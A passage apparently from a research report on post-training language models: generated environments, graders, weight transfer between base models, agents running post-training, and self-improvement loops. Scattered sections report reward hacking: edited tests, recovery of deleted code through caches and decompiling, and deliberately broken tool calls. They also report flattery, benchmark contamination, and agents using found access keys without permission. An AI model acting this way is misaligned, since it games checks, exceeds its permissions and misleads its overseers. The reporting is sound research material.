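This kind of automated check catches installations that don't run, but it can't guarantee that every task is sensible or that its grader is right. *EnvHarness* (2026) notes that developers have to generate far more environments than they need and filter them heavily, and that some errors still get through. Its method instead adds a programmable layer to an existing environment to adapt it to the agent. Agents that learned reusable skills this way scored up to 9 points higher on new tasks than agents that used the original environments.

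*LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both the faults in generated environments and the value of training on them. The system assembles each environment from reusable parts, including applications. If an application lacks a tool that a task requires, the system repairs the application, and the repair can carry over to other environments that use it. One round of repairs raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6% to 88.3%. The final set contains 5,465 environments covering 223 applications.

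Fine-tuning on these environments doubled Qwen3.6-27B's score on AutomationBench, from 16.0% to 32.0%. RL in the same environments raised the score of a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 37.6% to 40.3%. Because the models differ, these results don't show that fine-tuning is the better method. But the newer model scored higher before RL than the older one did after fine-tuning, and RL in thousands of working environments added less than 3 points.

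A small model can sometimes design useful practice for itself. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights redesigned its own training environment between rounds and did this better than much larger models from OpenAI and Google. It was training on a version of FrozenLake, a simple grid game where success is trivial to check. Real software and office work are much harder to grade.

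### Graders that a model can fool

A model trained with RL learns to do whatever earns a high score, even if that isn't the intended task. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes a well-known case of this reward hacking. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was asked to write code that would pass certain tests, it sometimes edited the tests instead. Anthropic reduced the problem in Claude 4 with better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring.

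The cheating that Cursor found in Composer 2.5 took more skill. In one deleted-feature task, the model found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code, worked out the cache's file format, and recovered the deleted function's name and inputs. In another task, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a piece of outside software. An engineer might reasonably do either at work, but the tasks were meant to train the model to write the missing code.

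GRPO makes this problem worse on hard tasks. Suppose a task is beyond the model's ability, and 15 of 16 attempts fail honestly while one passes by cheating. The cheating attempt gets an advantage of +3.87 and each honest one gets −0.26. If half the attempts had passed honestly, a cheating attempt would get only about +1. An unnoticed loophole therefore does the most damage on hard tasks, which a developer needs to keep a strong model learning.

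Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the main test of an environment's quality, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. One founder said a grader needs many rounds of correction. Cursor caught its two cases with AI agents that monitor training. Its model found more sophisticated workarounds as it became more capable, so a grader good enough at the start of a run may not be good enough at the end.

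Even an accurate grader gives poor guidance on a long task. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls and one of them names a tool that doesn't exist, that mistake hardly affects the final score. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback where the error occurs, in the form of a short hint such as a list of the available tools. The model with the hint serves as the teacher for the same model without it, and training shifts the model's probabilities for that turn towards the teacher's. Cursor also used this method for coding style and communication, but its announcement doesn't report how much the method helped on its own.

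Writing, strategy and much of research have no test suite. A developer can instead have another model grade the work against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. Patel and AJ report that OpenAI trained its Deep Research agent partly this way, and that more than 260 physicians wrote rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers. They expect rubrics to extend RL to many fields, and better reasoning models to be better judges.

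However, a rubric can leave out something that matters, and a judge can reward the wrong things. OpenAI's training on user preferences helped make GPT-4o flatter its users. DeepSeek limited how much it trained R1 with a learned grader for a similar reason. Some of the AI reviewers from the 2026 Red Queen experiments favoured AI-written papers over human ones, which suggests that newer judges are biased too.

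Cursor has also tried using its customers as graders. It turns their responses to Composer's work into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, users kept Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls, and to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions.

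## What carries over when a new base model arrives?

A new base model has had none of its predecessor's post-training. Redoing all the work behind that post-training could take many months, while repeating only the final training runs might take days. The size of the setback therefore depends on how much of the work is saved outside the old model's weights and can be reused.

### Inside and outside the weights

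An RL environment is a program, so a new model can practise in it as the old one did. Graders, curated problems and written-out reasoning are files that a developer can use with any language model, as DeepSeek did with R1's answers. Better training software also carries over: Ettinger and colleagues made RL training four times as fast while developing Olmo 3, which helps with any later model the software supports. Knowing what works may be more useful than any of these, since experiments used most of the computing in Olmo 3's post-training.

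DeepSeek also used R1's reasoning to train its own chat model, V3. The V3 technical report, from December 2024, describes how an internal R1 model wrote solutions for V3's fine-tuning data. The solutions were accurate but often too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek trained specialist models to write cleaner ones and filtered the results. V3's AIME score, the baseline for judging R1, therefore already included some help from R1's line of models.

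Some of what carries over still loses value. The old training tasks may be too easy for a stronger base model even before any RL. A scaffold can also compensate for a weakness the new model doesn't have. For example, if a scaffold shortens an agent's history every 20 steps because the old model lost track of long documents, a model without that problem will only lose useful details. The results so far are mixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold still worked when GPT-5 replaced GPT-5 mini, but AIDE²'s scaffold made no clear difference to Claude Fable 5's performance on machine-learning contests.

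A developer normally loses the weight changes from post-training when moving to a new base model. Those changes are small adjustments to billions of numbers, and they suit the network they came from.

### Adding the old changes to the new weights

Sometimes even the weight changes can carry over. If the two base models have the same design, a developer can calculate

new tuned weights = new base weights + (old tuned weights − old base weights)

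Suppose a weight was 0.20 in the old base model and 0.23 after post-training. If the same weight is 0.25 in the new base, the formula gives 0.28. Repeating this for every weight requires no training.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, used the method to make a chat model for Traditional Chinese. They continued pretraining Llama 2, a mostly English model from Meta, on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text, then added the difference between Meta's chat version and its base. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers 7.03 out of 10, compared with 6.13 for a model given ordinary fine-tuning on about 80,000 examples. A model given both the fine-tuning and the added difference scored 7.37.

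Adding the weight difference to another Chinese version of Llama made the model go back to English for many of its answers. It answered in Chinese on only 65% of general questions and 21% of safety questions. Adding half the difference fixed the language but lowered the score for general answers from 7.07 to 4.61. Half the difference worked well only when the model had first been given ordinary fine-tuning in Chinese.

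Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tried the method on an actual new release, Meta's step from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. They report that the 70-billion-weight version reached about 95% of the performance of Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own post-trained model. That sounds like a nearly free replacement for post-training, but the old model's scores make it less impressive:

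| Test | Llama 3 Instruct (old model) | Llama 3.1 base plus old weight changes | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 82.0 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 81.5 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 40.6 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.0 | 49.8 | 66.2 |
| API-Bank (using tools) | 85.2 | 82.9 | 90.0 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 76.2 | 75.9 | 80.1 |

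A developer who kept using Llama 3 Instruct would also have had 95% of the new model's performance. The transfer preserved the old post-training almost perfectly, but the new base added nothing to the average. Meta's better post-training for Llama 3.1 still added about 4 points.

The method is more useful when the new base model was trained on information that the old one wasn't. Cao and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on a document about an unfamiliar subject, then added the weight changes from Meta's post-training. The resulting model correctly answered 77% of 60 questions about the document, while Llama 3.1 Instruct got none right. The 70-billion-weight version lost little on other tests, but the 8-billion-weight version lost 9 points on a programming test and 11 on a function-calling test.

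Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, moved post-training weight changes in both directions between the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1. Adding the 3.0 changes to the 3.1 base model gave 29.9% on MATH, far below the 50.3% of Llama 3.1 Instruct. Adding the 3.1 changes to the 3.0 base model gave 44.7%, compared with 28.8% for Llama 3.0 Instruct. The second transfer achieved about three quarters of the improvement between the two Instruct models without the new base model, which suggests that most of the improvement on this test came from post-training.

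### When the weights are too far apart

To find out when transfer fails, Lin and colleagues treated five saved copies of OLMo 2, taken at different points in its training, as if they were successive base models. They fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added the weight changes to the other copies. The table gives GSM8K scores for two of the copies:

| Source of the weight changes | Added to the copy from the end of pretraining | Added to the copy from the end of mid-training |
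|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 65.5 |
| Early pretraining | 32.0 | 19.6 |
| Middle of pretraining | 39.8 | 17.3 |
| End of pretraining | 60.4 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 70.3 |
| Middle of mid-training | 22.6 | 77.1 |
| End of mid-training | 24.0 | 75.5 (ordinary fine-tuning) |

Fine-tuning a checkpoint from halfway through mid-training and adding the resulting weight changes to the finished model worked slightly better than fine-tuning the finished model directly. Changes from an early pretraining checkpoint cut the finished model's score from 65.5% to 19.6%. Lin and colleagues explain that transfer works when the two base models' weights are close enough that a model partway between them would also perform well. Two networks trained from different random starting weights can store the same skill in different places, in which case adding one network's changes to the other amounts to adding noise.

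A model badly damaged by a transfer can still be a good starting point for training. After another round of fine-tuning, the damaged model scored 78.6%, 3 points more than ordinary fine-tuning had achieved. Part of the gain may come from using the same examples twice, once to produce the transferred changes and once in the new training.

Whether post-training changes transfer between models seems to depend more on shared ancestry than on how the models generate text. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) transfers these changes from ordinary language models, which generate one token at a time, to diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once. The transfer improves results without further training when both models descend from the same pretrained model.

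A new generation often changes the design as well, and then the formula fails because the old numbers have no matching weights to be added to. Qwen3.5, for example, has fewer layers than Qwen3, uses another kind of attention in three quarters of its attention layers, and has a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, up from about 152,000. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) examined how such changes affect personal adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a phone's language model to one user. The main test was predicting how 19 people would tag films. Even when an update kept the design and changed only the weights, copying the old adapter lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and made 23% of the previously correct answers wrong.

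For a new design, Chen and colleagues distilled the old model instead. They had the old personal model label a set of film descriptions, then trained a new adapter to reproduce its probabilities. Across three generation changes, this kept the old accuracy and came within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's own tags. The tasks are much simpler than agent work, but the approach doesn't depend on the two models having similar weights. A leading company could use its old tuned model as a teacher, at least until the new model overtakes it.

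Pretraining can sometimes reuse old weights. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with several hundred billion weights that started from its predecessor's weights, even though its design was different. The developers copied the weights that still fit and set the rest randomly. The new model reached a given pretraining loss after 12.6 billion tokens instead of 21.5 billion. That is very early in a modern pretraining run, so the saving over a full run could be much smaller.

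### One recipe on several base models

The best-documented case of a recipe moving between base models comes from Ai2. It first developed its Tülu 3 recipe on Llama models, combining fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and RL with verifiable rewards. It then applied the recipe to OLMo 2, a family of models it had pretrained itself (Walsh, Soldaini et al., 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*).

All three stages transferred easily, as did most of the fine-tuning data and the RL problems. The team tried removing the non-English examples, because OLMo 2 isn't meant to be multilingual, but the average score fell by about half a point. The preference data needed more work because it partly consists of the model's own answers, so the team had to generate new ones with OLMo 2. They also dropped some of the other models that had supplied answers, because of their licences.

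The team also had to search for new learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The 13-billion-weight model needed extra RL because its mathematics scores after the first run were below those of an earlier trial version. The team added a run on school mathematics and another on competition problems.

Ai2 kept the same three stages for Olmo 3 but added long reasoning and new data for each stage. Ettinger and colleagues developed the recipe on models with at most 7 billion weights and then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-weight model. They still had to search for settings on each base model, because no theory predicts them. OLMo 2's largest model scored 4.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and its Olmo 3 counterpart scored 80.6%. The base models were much closer, averaging 53.9 and 61.9 in mathematics. Most of the improvement therefore seems to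 come from the new reasoning training, though mid-training included some preparation for it.

Factual recall, however, got worse. Olmo 3's base model did slightly worse than OLMo 2's on several tests of general knowledge, and after post-training it scored 30.9 on PopQA, compared with OLMo 2's 37.2. A better post-training recipe didn't make up for facts that the base model lacked.

Other researchers can use a published recipe too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's behaviour. It reuses Olmo 3's 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs but leaves out the RL.

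### Does a stronger base model gain more?

Lambert argues in Interconnects that bigger base models can absorb a wider range of changes, so scaling up pretraining also lets post-training move faster. The OLMo 2 family offers a rough test, because Walsh and colleagues used nearly the same recipe at four sizes. These are average scores over ten tests:

| Weights | After fine-tuning | After preference tuning | After RL |
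|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36.9 | 40.6 | 42.7 |
| 7 billion | 51.4 | 55.9 | 56.5 |
| 13 billion | 56.6 | 62.0 | 63.4 |
| 32 billion | 61.7 | 68.8 | 68.8 |

The last two stages, preference tuning and RL, together added 5 to 7 points at every size. The larger models started closer to 100, so they closed a larger share of the remaining gap, about 19% for the largest model and 9% for the smallest. Preference tuning accounts for this pattern, while RL helped the smallest model most. In the largest model, a 6-point fall in safety cancelled out RL's gains on other tests. The comparison is imperfect because the 1- and 32-billion-weight models used a different RL algorithm and slightly cleaner data.

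A change of design can upset a recipe even when the new base is better. Ai2's Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion weights, like the smaller Olmo 3, but replaces most of the attention layers with layers that keep a running summary of the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports higher average scores for the new base in every group of tests, from mathematics to factual questions. Ai2 then reused Olmo 3's post-training data with only small additions and stopped before RL. The preference data was identical for both models, and its effects were very different:

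| Test | Olmo 3, before and after preference tuning | Olmo Hybrid, before and after preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 → 23.5 | 6.7 → 10.1 |
| MATH | 65.1 → 79.6 | 66.7 → 72.9 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 51.0 → 69.3 | 47.3 → 57.3 |
| MMLU | 67.1 → 69.1 | 71.9 → 73.6 |
| AlpacaEval 3 (quality of chat answers) | 21.8 → 43.3 | 25.6 → 56.3 |

The same data added 17 points to the old model's AIME score and 3 to the new one's. The new base model kept its lead in knowledge and gained more in chat, but it fell behind in long reasoning. The data had been chosen through experiments on the old design, so it may have suited that design's strengths. Ai2 expects that adapting the data to the new model would help.

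Some of the trouble came from software. Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless the team turned off two optimisations in the program that generates its answers. One of them introduced small numerical errors that built up in the running summary. With it off, the model generated text at half to nine tenths of Olmo 3's speed. However, storing the summary more precisely gave similar scores with the optimisation on.

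Methods for finding improvements may carry over to a new base model better than the improvements themselves. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* that a change that helps one model may not help another. But the model they trained to propose changes also succeeded with a model family that was not part of its training.

### Post-training data moves into the base

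Developers can also train the next base model on post-training data. Ai2 mid-trained OLMo 2 on data that included worked mathematics problems written by GPT-4o, the practice problems that accompany GSM8K, and a large set of instructions with answers. In one trial, a mixture of 576 million tokens, about a third of it mathematics, raised the model's score on 200 GSM8K questions from 28.5% to 63.5%. By comparison, the RL stage later added 2.5 points to the 7-billion-weight model's GSM8K score.

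Olmo 3's mid-training included written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues judged candidate data mixtures partly by how well models trained on them responded to post-training. SpaceXAI used text from AI models in the longer mid-training it gave Grok 4.6 in 2026, but it hasn't disclosed how much of that text came from earlier post-training.

Later post-training looks less productive when mid-training has already taught part of what fine-tuning would teach. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues with copies of OLMo 2, the same fine-tuning added 31 to 36 points on GSM8K to the three copies from pretraining, but only 10 or 11 to the two from mid-training. The later copies still ended with much higher scores, but some of the gain that would once have been credited to post-training is now credited to the base model.

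### Accumulation or reset

How much survives each change of base determines whether post-training work can accumulate over many generations. As an illustration, suppose the work done on each base model adds an improvement equivalent to three doublings of pretraining compute. The total depends on the share of earlier improvements that carries over to the next base:

| Generation | Nothing carries over | Half carries over | Everything carries over |
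|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 doublings | 3 doublings | 3 doublings |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.25 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.6 | 12 |
| Limit | 3 | 6 | none |

If half carries over, the total cannot exceed six doublings, and in the long run further progress has to come from better pretraining. If 90% carries over, the limit is 30 doublings, so the losses would hardly matter for the first few generations.

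No one has measured what share of the gains carries over, and Olmo Hybrid suggests that it varies by ability. After the change of base, preference tuning's gain on AIME was only a fifth as large, while its gain in chat grew. Developers may be able to reverse such losses by adapting the data and searching for new settings, but a feedback loop would have to repeat those experiments each time it changed the base. The final runs are a smaller obstacle, since they usually take only days or weeks.

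## Can AI agents carry out post-training themselves?

When a new base model arrives, someone has to adapt the old training data to it and search for new settings. In a software feedback loop, AI agents would do that work. Researchers test whether agents can do it by giving them a small base model and asking them to improve it.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) is a widely used test of this kind. As Epoch AI describes it, an agent gets a base model with 1 to 4 billion weights, one H100 chip and ten hours. It chooses its own data and training methods, without starter code or human help. In each attempt, the agent trains the model for one of seven tests, and the overall score is an average across those tests and four base models. The best agent in the original study averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official post-trained versions of the same models. Those versions serve as the human baseline,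 but their developers had far more time and computing power and were building general-purpose models, whereas the agents had to do well on only one test at a time.

Agents did better when the goal was narrow and easy to score. One agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly. Google's own version of the model scores 67%.

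Some PostTrainBench agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a finished model they had downloaded, or using access keys they found to generate training data without permission.

### Carrying out a strategy and revising it

An agent can score low because it chose a poor strategy or because it executed a good one badly. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, separated these causes by analysing the logs of 1,338 PostTrainBench attempts. They counted the choice of training algorithm, data source and sequence of stages as strategy, and everything else, such as learning rates, data formats and bug fixes, as execution. They compared each training run with the next one in the same attempt.

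The agents changed strategy in 74 of 3,557 such transitions, or 2.1%. Their first choice of strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. When the initial strategy was identifiable from the logs, Anthropic's Claude Code began by fine-tuning all the model's weights 72% of the time, while OpenAI's Codex CLI began by training a small set of extra weights in 90% of cases.

The agents probably changed data somewhat more often than this, because the logs show the data source both before and after only 1,401 transitions. If the agents changed data as often in the other transitions, the overall rate would be closer to 4%, which is still rare.

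The submitted models beat their base models on all seven tests, and Lim and colleagues conclude that agents carry out post-training reliably. However, the researchers found no command that started training in 438 of the attempts, about a third, so "reliably" better describes the agents that did start training.

The team then tried to get an agent to change course. They used Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, with a Qwen3 base model of 1.7 billion weights. In one set of attempts, the agent also had a journal of its experiments, a library of advice drawn from open-source training software, and a second agent that diagnosed problems in each trained model. The AIME column counts a problem as solved if any of eight answers is correct:

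| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 | Share of gap to official model closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.8 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Trained by the agent alone | 64.7 | 32.0 | 3.3 | 49% |
| Trained by the agent with extra help | 77.3 | 62.8 | 5.6 | 75% |
| Official post-trained model | 88.7 | 66.5 | 33.3 | 100% |

The extra help nearly doubled the coding score but didn't change the agent's strategy. In three attempts that Lim and colleagues examined, the agent followed all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On HumanEval, it wrote an RL script but never ran it, and instead tried 14 variants of fine-tuning.

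Telling the agent which strategy to use worked better. For each test, the researchers copied one attempt partway through and told the copy to switch to a new strategy they specified. With the same time remaining, the copy beat the original on all three tests, with the largest gain, 17.44 points, on GSM8K. When told only to reconsider, without a named alternative, the agent kept its strategy every time. When a human reviewed the plan before training began, the agent accepted the reviewer's strategy and then stuck to it.

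The 17.44-point gain comes from a single pair of attempts. The unaided agent's scores on the same test had a standard deviation of almost 10 points, so part of the gain may be luck. The researchers also chose when to switch and what to switch to. A better strategy was evidently available, but an agent might not find it on its own. When agents changed algorithms unprompted, the results sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

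Newer models may behave differently. Lim and colleagues tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 but left them out of the controlled experiments because the models' results varied too much or the models contaminated the training data, for example with test questions.

### Improving the training algorithm

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a harder task, improving the training code of ten research projects. The projects range from RL for agents to making a model forget selected information. An agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 chip to edit the code and test its ideas. The researchers then run the edited code from scratch for up to 12 hours, without any weights the agent trained, and score the resulting model with an evaluation the agent couldn't use.

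A score of 0 means that the model has learned nothing about the task, 0.1 means that it performs as well as it does with the project's original algorithm, and 1 means that it performs perfectly. In one project, which shrinks a language model by removing weights, the original algorithm leaves the model with a perplexity (the exponential of its loss) of 53.4. Lowering the perplexity to 16.2 moves the loss 30% of the way to a perfect loss of 0, so the score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.37.

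Across 290 attempts by six AI systems, the average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250. Of the 290 attempts, 124 made the original code worse or produced no model. The scores look worse than they are because a perfect score is unattainable on most of the tasks. The benchmark has no human baseline, so nobody knows what an expert would score in the same four hours.

More than half of the edited submissions adjusted settings such as the length of training or the learning rate without changing how the model learns, and their average score was 0.126. Submissions that made deeper changes, to the objective, the training signal, the update rule or the data, averaged 0.226. Part of that difference may come from stronger systems attempting deeper changes more often. Raising the reasoning effort increased the share of deeper changes from 8% to 64% and the average score from 0.094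 to 0.196.

This seems to conflict with Lim and colleagues' finding that the agent used extra tokens to refine its existing strategy. But Chi and colleagues looked at what the final code changed, whereas Lim and colleagues counted changes of direction as the agent worked. More reasoning could lead an agent to choose a bolder plan at the start without making it more likely to abandon that plan later.

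### Training a model to choose experiments

Both studies suggest that agents are worse at choosing what to try than at carrying it out. Developers may be able to train agents directly to make better choices. In October 2026, Lin and colleagues described LM2LM, a method that uses RL to train one language model to propose improvements to others.

The natural reward for a proposal is its measured effect, but measuring it is expensive. Training a model with 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens takes about 45 hours on one of Nvidia's B200 chips. An RL run might need to score 25,600 proposals, which would take about 1.15 million chip-hours and cost more than $16 million. LM2LM replaces most of these experiments with predictions:

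1. The researchers run 100 real experiments and record each change and its result.
2. The model in training, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to a training recipe.
3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reads the records and predicts how much each proposal would reduce the loss. These predictions serve as the rewards.
4. At three points during training, the researchers run some of the proposals with the highest predictions and add the real results to the records.

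Step 4 is needed because the model being trained learns to write proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrates. In a longer run with no new records, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, which is below chance. With regular updates, accuracy was still 61% at the end.

Lin and colleagues tested the trained model by running its proposals for real. The table shows the average reduction in loss for ordinary language models, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. A negative number means that the proposals made the loss worse. For the last column, the researchers repeated the training without any experiments on Qwen3 models:

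| Source of the proposals | New tasks | Tasks from the unseen Qwen3 family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 20.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol with records of past experiments | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 53.7 |

The trained model gained more than twice as much as GPT-6 Sol, even on a model family it had never seen. The whole process, including RL, cost about $56,000. However, on the new tasks it beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only 52% of the situations tested, so its higher average came more from the size of its wins than from how often it won. About 39% of its proposals increased the loss.

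All these experiments involved pretraining small models. Lin and colleagues leave post-training to future work, along with longer projects in which an agent has to plan and run many experiments.

### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI runs its own tests of how well its models can do AI research. In July 2026, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on a combined measure, the RSI (recursive self-improvement) index, and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. According to The Decoder, the tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up low-level code, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the full tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The index therefore can't be read as the percentage of tasks a model completed, or as a measure of how close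 OpenAI is to automating its research.

OpenAI also used Sol to post-train GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work. The Decoder reports that the instructions given to Sol covered training configurations, the choice of chips, and how to launch and check the run. Sol may therefore have mostly followed an established recipe, which agents already do well.

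OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives newer results but reports the tests separately. On 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to solving 32. This was better than Sol but below OpenAI's threshold for "High" self-improvement capability. The tests also include a version of PostTrainBench shortened to five hours, on which a model gets full marks if it matches the official post-trained version.

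Outside evaluators have found such abilities hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) had to discard so many of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts for cheating that several long tasks had no data left. METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

### When people have already found the easy gains

Agents have more trouble with code that experts have already optimised. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to pretrain a small language model to a target loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. In 2026, METR used the contest to compare the cost of progress by agents and by people.

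METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. From this, METR concluded that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same speedup. Above that budget, hiring people is better value.

METR let agents spend up to $10,000 each on model use and chips, starting from a record training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. At the rate METR estimated for human work, $10,000 would have made training about 4% faster. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no improvement that held up when METR repeated the measurements.

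The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. The maintainer praised a few ideas, including GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". Agents that edit research code in AI4AI-Bench had a similar tendency.

The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% speedup costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Wasteful experiments made up 70–90% of most runs' costs, and the starting record already included some AI-written improvements. METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would have produced a much larger speedup. It didn't test people and agents working together, which could be more productive than either alone.

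Post-training may suit agents better than this contest does. METR expects some post-training improvements to be cheap to check, whereas confirming a better pretraining method at full scale can cost millions of dollars in computing.

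## Do the gains build on one another from round to round?

If AI agents can post-train a model, they can repeat the process with the improved model. The gains compound only if each round makes the next round's gains larger or faster. A loop can improve a system in every round without its gains compounding.

Suppose a model solves 40% of the problems on a test, and each round of training closes 30% of the remaining gap to 100%. The score rises to 58%, 71% and then 79%, so the gains shrink from 18 points to 13 and then 9. The model doesn't get better at improving itself, because each round closes the same share of the gap.

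A score that can't exceed 100% can also hide compounding. If a model started at 40% and closed 30%, 40% and 50% of the remaining gap in successive rounds, it would be getting better at improving itself, yet its gains would shrink from 18 points to 17 and then 13. A fairer test gives the old and new improvers the same starting system and budget, then compares how much each improves it. Most experiments report only the gain from each round, which is weaker evidence.

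### Self-training with an exact checker

Strozzi tested whether gains compound in Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, when it has no stronger model to learn from. Each task gives the model two examples of a text transformation, such as a date before and after reformatting, and the model has to write a program that performs it. An exact checker then runs the program on examples the model hasn't seen.

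In each round, the model attempted new tasks, the checker kept the programs that worked, and Strozzi trained the next version on them. There were two rounds in each of four independent runs. The table shows the average rise, in percentage points, in the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Test tasks | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier set | 7.2 | 1.9 |
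| Harder set | 5.1 | 2.8 |

The 100% limit on scores doesn't explain the slowdown. The starting model solved 46% of the easier tasks. Round 1 closed about 13% of the remaining gap, and round 2 closed only about 4%. In one run, improvement on the harder set seemed to accelerate, with gains of 3.2 and then 3.9 points, but the pattern disappeared when Strozzi repeated the whole training process.

With 64 attempts per task, the starting model overtook the self-trained model on both sets in all four runs. On the easier set, it solved 68.0% of tasks, while one self-trained model solved 61.5%. Strozzi concludes that self-training amplified abilities the model already had and that the gains did not compound.

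Self-training also made another improvement less useful. Strozzi trained a critic to choose among candidate programs, which raised the success rate by 9 points over a simpler selection rule. The critic can help only when the candidates behave differently on the hidden examples, and self-training made that rarer.

But the experiment ran for only two rounds, which can't establish a long-term trend, and its tasks all use one artificial programming language. The training had no bonus for exploring unusual solutions, so it could reinforce only programs that the model already found. ProRL, which reported new abilities, trained for much longer.

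### Other loops that level off

Longer experiments show a similar slowdown. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran five rounds of self-training on medical questions with a 1.5-billion-weight model. With STaR, which keeps reasoning that leads to correct answers, scores rose and then fell. A new method that collected more hard examples kept improving the model, but by less each round. In *ImProver 2* (2026), which trained a model to rewrite mathematical proofs, the best versions came from the second or third round.

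Loops that change the scaffold as well as the weights also tend to make their largest gain early. *CoEvoBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve a system by changing both its scaffold and its model. In 25 of the 28 runs that improved the system and passed an audit, the first improvement was the largest.

*Recursa* (2026) gives scores for every round of a system built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. After an initial set-up, the system met every grading criterion on 31% of 100 test tasks. The first round of learning raised this to 46%, and the next four rounds gave 54%, 42%, 49% and 46%. With 100 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 5 points, so much of the variation after the first round may be noise.

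A large first gain is unsurprising if the starting system has obvious faults. The gains could still compound if later ones grew, but in these experiments they mostly didn't. In CoEvoBench's longer runs, the only two late improvements came from revising the scaffold and then retraining the model to suit it. Switching between methods may therefore restart a loop that has stalled on one of them.

### A rapid rise in mathematics

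Yin and colleagues' recursive on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher that is a copy of itself with access to the solutions, looks much more like compounding at first. Every training step also updates the teacher, so every step is a round. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on four mathematics competitions:

| Training step | Average score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
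| 0 | 21.4 | 3,548 |
| 10 | 25.9 | 4,585 |
| 20 | 42.6 | 7,463 |
| 30 | 66.4 | 15,877 |
| 50 | 65.2 | 20,050 |

The gains grew over the first three sets of ten steps, from 4.5 points to 16.7 and then 23.8. The improved teachers seem to have contributed. In a controlled comparison, Qwen3-8B reached 65.8% with an updated teacher and 48.0% with a frozen one. The original teacher usually encouraged the student to stop after a wrong answer, while later teachers more often encouraged it to go back and check.

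The rise ended by step 50, although answers kept getting longer. In a longer run, the 8-billion-weight model stayed between 61% and 66% from step 50 to step 200.

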